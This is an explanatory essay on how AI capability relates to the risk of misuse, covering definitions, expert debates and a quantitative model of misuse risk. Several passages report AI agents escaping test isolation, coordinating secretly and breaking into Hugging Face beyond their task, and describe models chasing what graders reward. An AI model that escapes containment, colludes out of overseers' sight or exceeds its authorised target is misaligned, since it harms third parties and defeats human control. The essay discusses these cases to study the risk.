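# The relation between AI capability and the risk of misuse

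## What do misuse, capability and understanding mean here?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. The systems that worry people most are general-purpose ones, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text, images and computer code and can then answer questions, write, program and operate other software. Criminals already use them for scams, fraud, blackmail and making sexual images of people without their consent, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by an international group of experts.

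Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how much the risk of misuse depends on how good AI systems are, and about whether it matters if a system understands what it produces. Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. In public argument, people often use "capable", "intelligent" and "powerful" interchangeably, and they stretch "misuse" to cover almost anything that goes wrong with a computer.

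### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse here means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. *Addressing Misuse*, an outline of one approach to AI safety, also requires that the harm go against the developer's wishes. That condition suits a company deciding whom to block, but it would exclude a fraud ring that trained its own system, so the wider definition is more useful.

In an accident, the system gets something wrong and causes harm that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues mention invented facts, flawed computer code and misleading advice. For example, someone might take the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot made up the figure. In misuse, a person uses the system to cause harm on purpose, and the system may work perfectly, as when a swindler has a chatbot write a letter to trick a pensioner out of her savings.

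Misalignment is a different problem, in which the system performs well but towards an aim that its developers and users did not intend. The clearest large example so far is a break-in in July 2026 that involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with tools. An ordinary chatbot only answers, for example by recommending a restaurant, while an agent can compare menus, book the table and put the booking in your diary.

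OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by running them as agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, some of which may have had no solution. It had lowered the safeguards that normally make its models turn down risky requests, and had tried to cut the test computers off from the internet. The agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. No user had asked for an attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

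Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated more by finding out how the automatic scorer worked than by getting the test's solutions, which OpenAI (2026) had at first described as their goal. Many agents could already produce the right answers by a shortcut, but they acted as if the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI later reported that the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

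OpenAI's staff had set the agents to hack, weakened the safeguards and failed to contain the result, so one could fairly call the case partly an accident on the company's part. It still counts as misalignment because the agents worked skilfully towards something nobody had assigned. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents even described the attack in their written reasoning as outside their task, but joined it anyway. If a criminal had directed the same agents at the same target, the damage might have been identical, but the case would have been misuse. The remedy would also have been different, because checking who the users are does not help when no user is at fault.

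OpenAI later turned the episode into a test of whether a model that faces a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that customers get, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. So a more capable model doesn't necessarily behave worse. But OpenAI wrote the test itself after spending the summer working on this failing, so a zero is weak evidence about misalignment in general. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still found the next version "pretty misaligned", because it tended to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward.

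### Capability, understanding, generality and real-world power

Capability is what a system can do, as its performance on tasks shows. Test conditions matter a great deal, because a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual filters to find the upper limit of its models' hacking skill. Safeguards are the refusals, monitoring and access limits that a developer puts in place. They restrict who can use a capability but don't remove it. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names for this reason, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to all paying subscribers. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

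Understanding is harder to define. The word refers to a quality beyond capability, such as a grasp of meaning or a working model of the world, that good performance may or may not show. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant, but nobody thinks it knows what money is. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a system that can explain a joke or find a fault in a contract also lacks understanding. Capability tests do not settle the question, because both sides can accept the same scores.

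Generality is the range of things a system can do. A chess program that can beat every living player but can't write a thank-you note is usually called narrow AI. General-purpose systems have a much wider range, but their performance is uneven. Bengio and colleagues call it "jagged" because the systems succeed on hard problems but fail on some that look easy. On a scale kept by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed an older Anthropic model in software engineering, 164 to 167, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6 Astra's successor solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

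Because AI capabilities are uneven, a general score is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. A system with a middling average may be excellent at the one thing a criminal needs, while a top-ranked model may do badly at a routine step that a harmful project depends on.

Real-world power is what a system can change, and capability is only one part of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it may take, who is using it and what safeguards surround it. A model that can only produce text in a chat window could ruin a company if it were given the company's email account and permission to make payments, even though its capability would be the same. They also note that severe harm can come from human misuse of systems that have little autonomy. A weak tool may do more harm in the hands of someone with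 money, patience and accomplices than a far more capable one in the hands of someone who is only trying it out.

However, capability and power are not fully separate. The agents in the July break-in started with very little access and used their skill to get more. They also pooled their work, and Wijk and colleagues judged that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached the same results, even if it ran for a long time.

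As of December 2026, the best models can help solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, as OpenAI reports of GPT-6 Astra. That month, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about the shapes of spaces. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof of a counterexample, according to a public build report described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The best models can also keep long projects going. In one experiment described by Hindustan Times, Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system for a laptop. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, none met the group's standard for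 an employee.

### What a system adds

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than without it. For example, if one group of home cooks has a chatbot, another has only cookbooks, and everyone makes a soufflé, the uplift is the difference in how many soufflés rise. Researchers who study dangerous tasks use the same design, typically with a comparison group that has the internet but no AI. Uplift can be zero, or negative if people trust bad advice from the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a methods paper, avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

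Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Suppose a chatbot explains how a notorious poison affects the body, and the same information is on the first page of search results. The answer may look shocking, and the developer may have good reasons to block it, but it brings the user no closer to hurting anyone than a search engine would have. In a hypothetical case where 20 in 100 people can complete some harmful step with a search engine, and 21 can with a search engine and a chatbot, the chatbot accounts for one of the 21.

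This argument is sound for single facts but gets weaker as the help gets better. A search engine returns pages, and the reader still has to find the right ones, notice which are wrong, and work out what to do when something fails. A system that does that work may add a good deal even if every fact in its answers was already public.

Companies have written safety rules that compare the help a model gives with what people can get from other sources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such rules, quotes one developer that sets its critical threshold at the point where a model gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer scored only 25% on this point because it never specified how much uplift is material.

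Bengio and colleagues count existing AI models among the "other tools" in the comparison, so the baseline rises as new models are released. Each new model can add little risk over the one before it while the whole series adds a lot, and a developer who looks only at the latest step will keep finding that the extra risk is small. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the baseline permanently because their developers cannot withdraw them.

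Dual use means that the same thing serves good and bad purposes, as lockpicks serve both locksmiths and burglars. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the thief who wants to get in. During the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team used AI models of its own to contain the intruders and reconstruct what they had done. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025, in which a Google agent that searches for unknown flaws reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. Knowing that a model has become better at finding flaws is therefore not enough to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more, a question that security writers call the offence-defence balance.

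### Three claims about capability and danger

People who argue about misuse tend to rest their case on one of three claims, and at least two of these contradict each other.

One view is that danger rises with capability. For misuse, *Addressing Misuse* gives the basic reason that AI could provide any user with weapons expertise and a large workforce. For misalignment, Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that more capable systems may be more likely to work against their developers undetected, that people will give them more work and wider access, and that they would be better at causing trouble if they tried. Sienicki and Sienicki object that capability doesn't lead directly to danger, because access, human use and safeguards come in between. If danger does simply rise with capability, people with a better model should get further with harmful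 tasks, and the worst recorded cases should involve the best tools available at the time.

Another claim is that systems without understanding are harmless, because a program that only rearranges words cannot plot or bear a grudge. The claim is easy to test, since one clear case of serious harm through a system that nobody credits with understanding would refute it.

According to the last claim, such systems can do harm, but they are dangerous in a different way, because of what they fail to notice. A writing tool helps with a swindle because it can't recognise one, and an agent follows an instruction well past the point where a person would have stopped to ask. If this is right, these harms should differ in kind from those that result from great skill, and should need different defences. The Hugging Face agents are a poor example of this, since they had identified the attack as out of bounds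 in their own reasoning before they joined it.

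## Does an AI system have to understand anything to be dangerous?

Yann LeCun has long argued that AI systems understand too little to be feared. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up working on an alternative to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Other critics agree that these models understand little but consider them dangerous for that reason. Still others think understanding is irrelevant, because only what a system does can hurt anyone.

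### The house cat

LeCun has used his favourite comparison since at least February 2023, when he posted that a house cat has far more common sense and understanding of the world than any language model. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces the post. In May 2024 he turned the cat on people who fear losing control of AI. A researcher who was leaving OpenAI had called for urgent work on controlling systems much smarter than humans, and LeCun answered that someone should first come up with the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a cat. That October he explained himself to the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes at length. A cat, he said, has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and today's models have none of these. His argument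 comes out roughly like this:

1. To take control away from people, a system would have to reason, plan and foresee what its actions will do.
2. That requires a working model of the world, which a cat has and a language model lacks.
3. So today's language models cannot take control away from people.

According to Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?*, LeCun was asked whether AIs would soon "grow so powerful that they pose a hazard to us", and he called the idea "complete B.S." His answer tends to be retold as a claim that AI is not dangerous, but the question was only about how powerful the machines would become. He was not asked whether someone with ordinary access to an AI could use it to harm people.

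In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun defines a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. For example, a shopper can tell what will happen if she pulls a tin from the bottom of a pyramid, even if she has never tried it. With such a model, a system can search for actions that would achieve a goal. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search and just adds one word after another. He grants that some newer systems write many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he regards this as a very primitive kind of search.

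Most of his evidence for what AI lacks involves physical tasks. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him saying that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. These are fair examples, but breaking into a computer doesn't require physical skill. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face worked together over many steps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems cannot plan at all.

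LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the enclosures around them were leaky and badly designed. He is right about the enclosures but wrong about the request, because the outside reviewers found that the agents had described the attack as outside their task. Still, one break-in is far short of control of humanity, so his conclusion could hold even if the second step of his argument overstates what the models lack.

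An AI system may need little understanding to be dangerous when a human supplies the goal and the plan. A fraudster who uses a language model already has the abilities LeCun credits to the cat. She knows how people behave, remembers what she tried yesterday and has worked out what to do tomorrow. The model only has to do the part she hands over, just as a getaway car can help bank robbers without understanding anything. Even if all three steps of LeCun's argument are true, they don't show whether her fraud will succeed.

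The argument still implies a limit on what criminals can delegate to AI. If models can't plan, criminals have to, and the number of serious plots stays tied to the number of people able to devise one. That would be a protection, but it weakens as agents take on longer tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in a cyberattack against about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

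LeCun responded to that report by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would hurt their open competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He may be right about the motive, but a company can also profit from a true warning.

Yann LeCun was just as dismissive in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it was so good at finding security flaws. *Yann Le Cun, ancien directeur scientifique en IA chez Meta* (2026), a French account of the episode, quotes him calling the drama "BS from self-delusion". He was replying to a security firm, Aisle, which had said that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis. If Aisle was right, Anthropic had less of a lead than it suggested,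 but anyone with a cheaper model could already misuse much of the same skill.

LeCun has one argument that bears directly on misuse. At VivaTech, a Paris trade fair, in June 2026, he described language models as a way of spreading knowledge rather than generating it. He compared blocking them to resisting the printing press, and he answered security fears by saying that email had brought spam and scams and people had fixed those. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports the talk, and TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes his slogan from the same fair: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

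This is a claim about marginal risk, and it holds better for AI that supplies single facts than for AI that does the work itself. "Fixed" is also too strong, since scams persist and criminals now use AI to run them. LeCun has since narrowed the claim. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI reproduces existing knowledge except in mathematics and software development, according to Park (2026), who covered the event for the Korean outlet iNews24. The software exception covers the field in which computer break-ins happen.

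In Seoul, LeCun also said that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Developers do this, but LeCun champions open-weight models (NDTV, *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, 2026), and anyone who downloads such a model can try to change that tuning.

LeCun does not always hold that a lack of understanding makes a system safe. In a lecture in April 2026, he complained that almost none of the agents then available could predict the outcome of their own actions. He called this a very bad way to act and added that it "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Here he treats the lack of a world model as a source of danger. He thinks good engineering can prevent the trouble, which may be why he also says he has zero concern.

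### Mediocre AI with access

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, agrees with LeCun that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do almost everything people can. He drew the opposite lesson. In 2023 Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, described what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI. The argument has these steps:

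1. Today's systems are unreliable and make things up.
2. Companies are giving them to huge numbers of people anyway, and connecting them to other software.
3. Harm depends less on intelligence than on power, which often comes down to access.
4. So a system can do serious harm without being intelligent, and can do it now.

The argument depends mainly on its third step. Marcus gives the example of a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world with modest intelligence and a great deal of access he should never have had. LeCun and Marcus have nearly the same opinion of language models but reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about whether people will keep weak systems away from important controls.

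The first step, on unreliability, is harder to defend when Marcus turns to criminals. He quotes a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, on fraud, impersonation and propaganda. In these cases the criminal benefits from something the model does well, such as copying how a particular person writes, and its tendency to make things up is at worst a nuisance. "Mediocre AI" therefore covers two dangers that should move in opposite directions as models improve, so it is a mistake to treat both as unreliability and expect progress to fix them. A medical assistant that invents fewer doses harms fewer patients, but a model that makes fewer mistakes also writes more convincing fraudulent letters.

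Marcus also imagines a worse scenario, in which AI-assisted terrorism leads to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen. He gives no probability for it and says that nobody has any idea how likely it is.

A well-known image of a system without understanding is the "stochastic parrot", from the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a program that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because that habit has always worked with human writers. Much of the paper is about harm, though it is sometimes remembered as a claim that language models are feeble. One harm it discusses is deliberate misuse. People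 who don't care whether a text is true can use a model to produce large amounts of plausible writing, including extremist propaganda, even if the model understands none of it.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that language is so central to how people understand one another that it is hard to read fluent text without imagining a mind behind it. Sellers then use the label "AI" for chatbots, photo software and systems that screen job applicants, so the chatbot's apparent intelligence makes the other products seem intelligent too. An official who has had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot may be more willing to let a very different program decide who gets benefits. In an interview with GeekWire, they raise similar concerns about hiring, prison sentences and decisions about where to police.

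The cases cited in this debate are real and some are dreadful, but they don't all support the same conclusion. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters, because a face-matching program had searched 49 million photographs and linked his driving licence to a still from a video of a theft. The detectives admitted the mistake only when Williams held the still next to his own face. In February 2023 the city's police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for eleven hours after a program matched her to footage of a car thief who was not visibly pregnant. In both cases the program was wrong and the police trusted it. A more accurate program would have prevented both arrests without understanding anything about faces, and so would a detective who compared the images with the person.

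Bender and Hanna also describe apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, which pupils have used to harass classmates. These apps do harm by working as intended, so a better one would do more harm. The same may be true of The Gospel, a system that, in their account, Israel's military used to enlarge its list of targets in Gaza, including blocks of flats where a single Hamas member might live. The harm they describe there comes largely from how quickly the system produces targets and how many it produces, whatever the quality of its judgement.

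Lack of understanding matters less to this argument than its supporters suggest. Much of the time the actual problem is unreliability, and in some of the worst cases the tool was reliable enough. The point about fluency does hold up. People check a tool that looks crude, but they give a chatbot's well-phrased answer less scrutiny than it deserves, and better phrasing makes its remaining mistakes harder to spot. These harms also need their own remedies. Bender and Hanna ask for openness about automated decisions and a quick way to correct wrong ones, which would have helped Williams but would not stop a blackmailer.

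Fluency matters to misuse as well, because a criminal can exploit people's trust in a system or deceive the system itself. In the operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers deceived Claude about what they were doing. A system that understood the situation better might have detected the deception, but it might not have, since con artists also deceive people who understand what fraud is.

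### Good enough

According to *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, a summary published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in a 2025 lecture there that technologies have historically had their greatest effect by making something people could already do, and wanted to do, cheap, fast and easy on a large scale. She thinks optimists and pessimists alike focus on AGI as the decisive moment. Her argument doesn't depend on machines making mistakes or on people trusting them too much.

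AI can do harm by making it easy to produce things that people trust because they used to be difficult to produce. A landlord reads a warm two-page reference and assumes that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on it. A clerk trusts a customer's voice on the telephone because, until recently, imitating it took a gifted mimic. Once anyone can produce the letter or the voice in seconds, neither is reliable evidence, even if each forgery is no better than a skilled person could have made before. Tufekci calls the technology that does this "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" and thinks it can cause chaos long before AGI, or without it.

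Like LeCun, she uses the printing press as an example. He credits it with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. She says it led to religious wars that killed a larger share of people than all major wars and pandemics since combined. Both attribute a great deal to one machine. Dynastic rivalry and the desire for territory also drove those wars, and NDTV notes that historians dispute parts of the story about Ottoman bans. But the two accounts are compatible, since a technology can benefit people over three centuries and still be a catastrophe for those who live through the first.

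For misuse, the useful part of Tufekci's argument is its attention to quantity. Comparing the best forgery a person could make before AI with the best one possible now may show almost no difference, even if the number of forgeries in circulation has gone up a thousandfold. The harm depends on how quickly banks, courts and landlords find new kinds of proof. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to spread over decades, which would leave more time to adapt.

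### A toddler with a gun

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI and politics publication Transformer, challenges the whole dispute more directly. It argues that serious harm in a field such as biology or hacking requires ability in that field, which a system can have without general intelligence, so catastrophe could come before AGI. Because AI performance so far has been uneven, the article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. It adds that a model may not seem intelligent at all and still be dangerous, just as a toddler with a gun can be deadly.

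The image of a toddler with a gun muddles the argument slightly. The toddler is dangerous because he doesn't understand what a gun is, which illustrates Marcus's worry about ignorance combined with access. In misuse, the AI system is the gun, and the adult holding it knows just what she is doing. The system is useful to her because it does what she directs it to do, as a gun fires when she pulls the trigger.

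There is a strong case for ignoring understanding when assessing the risk of misuse, because understanding can affect misuse only if it changes what a system does. If two systems would give the same answer to every possible request, but only one understood what it was saying, a criminal would get the same help from either, and his victims would lose the same amount.

Transformer concedes that some risks, such as loss of control, do rely on AGI. The break-in at Hugging Face makes that concession look too generous, because OpenAI temporarily lost control of agents that by most definitions fell short of general intelligence. Permanently losing control of everything may well require more capable agents.

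The article also moves too quickly from ability to disaster when it says that an ill-intentioned expert needs "just a model" with powerful biological abilities to develop a novel weapon. The expert would still need a laboratory, money, time and some luck, none of which the model supplies. A narrow ability can make a system dangerous even if it isn't enough on its own to produce a weapon.

### Where understanding could still matter

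The thought experiment assumes that the two systems match on every request, but tests can cover only a sample of requests. People who understand how something works can often handle a case that wasn't in the textbook, so understanding gives some assurance about untested situations. A system without it could do well on the sample and fail on other requests.

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that developers hire experts to write good answers to common questions and train the model on them, but the supply of questions is endless. When someone asks an uncommon one, he says, the system that had seemed so smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". If he is right, this should hinder some criminals more than ordinary users, because an unusual scheme takes the model further from what its developers prepared it for. It would do little to hinder a swindler who wants a polite letter that appears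 to come from a bank, because such letters are very common.

An AI system's errors offer less protection against misuse when the user can catch them. LeCun points out that a computer can run a program and check a mathematical proof, so developers can let a system grade its own work in those fields and learn from the result. Users benefit in the same way. Someone who tries to break into a computer usually learns immediately whether an attempt has worked, and can have the model try again. In a laboratory, wrong advice may not come to light for weeks, and even then the faulty step may be unclear. An expert might spot the bad advice in advance, but a novice, who needs the help more, often can't. In some controlled experiments, wrong advice from AI has held users back.

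An unreliable AI system can still be dangerous if its user loses little from each failure. If a fraudster sends a million messages and one in ten thousand succeeds, a hundred people lose their money, and the 999,900 failures cost him almost nothing. A person who has one chance, with expensive materials and a real prospect of getting caught or hurt, needs an assistant that is nearly always right. If reliability depends on understanding, then a system's lack of understanding does more to prevent rare, elaborate crimes than cheap, repetitive ones.

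Understanding may also reduce some risks and increase others. An agent that could foresee the results of its actions, as LeCun wants, would make fewer mistakes for honest users and be better able to recognize that a request was part of a crime. But if it helped anyway, it would be more useful to the criminal.

### After the proofs of 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in collaboration with Claude. The counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture followed within weeks. These results undercut LeCun's 2024 claim to the Wall Street Journal that language models only seem to reason and in fact regurgitate what they have seen in training, since there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the model to repeat.

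NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's skeptical reply to Elon Musk, who had welcomed the world to the "Singularity". LeCun wrote that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to an 8-year-old. Some people replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun still has a point about robots. But his claim has narrowed from a general lack of reasoning to a lack of competence in the physical world, and he now says language models are good at mathematics and coding.

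Whether the proofs show understanding is a separate question. Someone who thinks language models are parrots, repeating text without understanding it, can reply that a parrot will eventually produce a proof if it gets enough attempts and a proof checker such as Lean rejects the failures. But anyone who makes this reply has conceded the point that matters for misuse. If search and checking can settle a question that defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years, then a system's lack of understanding is no reason to assume that a particular problem is beyond it, provided someone can check the answer.

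Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, matters more to criminals. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist future quantum computers. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose launch LeCun had attributed to self-delusion three months earlier, worked with one researcher and halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. No one was yet relying on HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, so the discovery helped defenders. In November, Anthropic published four more papers on related systems. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reported that one contained a new attack and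 three strengthened the case that certain systems are secure.

These results are weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal can do. Specialists at Anthropic and OpenAI obtained them with costly computing and, in some cases, with models that the public cannot use. The results also come from fields where a machine can check the answer, which is where LeCun's theory would predict success. He can still maintain that today's systems are clumsy with physical objects, that somebody else has to do the manual part of any physical crime, and that no current system is about to rule humanity. Even if he is right, a bank or hospital whose computers are connected to the internet has little reason to feel safer.

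Marcus's claim that the systems are unreliable has also weakened, at least where answers are easy to check. His point about access is stronger than when he made it, because companies have since given agents access to email accounts, code and payment systems that the chatbots of 2023 could not use. Bender and Hanna's observation about fluent language applies to capable systems too. A detective who believes a wrong match because a computer produced it would be just as mistaken if the computer could also prove theorems, and he might be harder to convince otherwise.

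## How does a model's capability turn into harm?

A mathematical proof or a broken signature scheme shows how skilled an AI system is, but that skill causes harm only when somebody uses it, and people who attempt difficult crimes often fail for reasons that have little to do with computers. Nuclear engineers faced a similar gap between a hazard and an accident. In the 1970s they began listing the events that must happen before anyone gets hurt and estimating the probability of each. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, have applied this method to AI misuse. It offers a way to work out when a better model should make harm more likely.

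### The formula

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break misuse risk into four quantities and multiply them:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, fifty art forgers each try to sell four fake paintings a year. On average, 3.6 of those 200 attempts (1.8%) succeed, and each success costs the buyer $1 million, so the expected harm is $3.6 million a year.

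To find the marginal risk, the harm that AI adds, one does the sum twice:

marginal risk = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

If the same forgers cause $4 million of harm with a chatbot and $3.6 million without one, the marginal risk is $0.4 million. Because marginal risk is a difference and not a ratio, it depends heavily on the size of the original problem. An AI system that triples a $10 million problem adds $20 million of harm, while one that makes a $10 billion problem 5% worse adds $500 million.

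Murray and colleagues count attackers and attempts separately because AI could change them for different reasons. A tool that makes forgery look easy may tempt people who would never have tried, while a tool that saves time lets experienced forgers make more attempts. Because the four factors multiply, raising each by only half would increase harm about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Changes can also cancel out. If there were twice as many forgers but each was half as likely to succeed, the total harm would stay the same.

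### One hard step

The chance of success needs more detail, because a complicated crime is a chain of steps and usually fails if any of them fails. Suppose a forger has to research a painter's lost work, find canvas of the right age, write a convincing ownership history, paint the picture and persuade a buyer. Suppose too that her chances at these steps, each assuming that she has got that far, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. Her overall chance is

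0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.018

which is the 1.8% used above. A chatbot that does the research perfectly raises it to 0.02. A machine that paints well enough half the time, instead of one time in ten, raises it to 0.09. With 200 attempts a year, the perfect research adds $0.4 million of harm and the unreliable painting machine adds $14.4 million.

Painting is the bottleneck, the step that most often makes the project fail. Improving a step multiplies the overall chance of success by that step's new chance divided by its old one. Perfecting the research can multiply the overall chance by 1.11 at most, while perfecting the painting could multiply it by ten. So capability matters most where it removes a bottleneck, and adds little where it helps with steps people already do well. The table shows how the forgers' chances change as AI improves one step after another.

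| Help from AI | Chance per attempt | Successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 3.6 |
| Perfect research | 0.02 | 4 |
| Perfect canvas as well | 0.025 | 5 |
| Perfect ownership history as well | 0.05 | 10 |
| Painting that works half the time as well | 0.25 | 50 |

Tests of these systems would have shown steady progress in every row of the table, but the harm hardly changes at first and then grows fivefold with the last improvement. If nobody could have painted the picture without AI, the harm would have stayed at zero until the last row. Risk can therefore stay flat through several generations of models and then jump, so a record of little harm so far is weak evidence about the next model.

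Once AI removes a bottleneck, a different step becomes the main obstacle. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the SaferAI researchers' plain-language account of their work, scores each step by its share of the total difficulty, using the logarithm of its success rate. By that measure, painting makes up 57% of the forger's difficulty. With the painting machine, painting, ownership history and selling each make up 29%, and no single improvement can more than double her chances. The researchers found a similar shift in their estimates for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Gaining higher permissions on a computer was a bigger obstacle than moving from one computer to the next for attackers without AI, but moving between computers was the bigger obstacle for attackers with the AI of late 2025.

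Other researchers identify bottlenecks by the resources each step takes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 real incidents and, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, treats any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck. Such a step may not be one where the attack is likely to fail. For example, a forger may be certain to produce a good ownership history, but only after six months in the archives. If AI cuts that to a day, her chance of success per attempt stays the same, but she can make many more attempts.

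Computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, provide something close to a natural experiment in what happens when attackers gain a tool they lacked. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the hardest step, often by a factor of ten or more, is making a tool that can take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers who apparently had everything else ready had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage by Halstead and Righetti's estimate. But states have carried out the recent major worm attacks, so the leak is better evidence of how much a missing tool helps a well-resourced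 group than of how much it would help a beginner.

Halstead and Righetti also asked security experts and forecasters (17 to 21 people in each round) to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build such a tool in three months, with no safeguards. The panel's estimates of the total risk rose roughly three- to fivefold. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both dates now look late, because the survey came before Claude Mythos. At the time, models could find security flaws but were weak at exploiting them.

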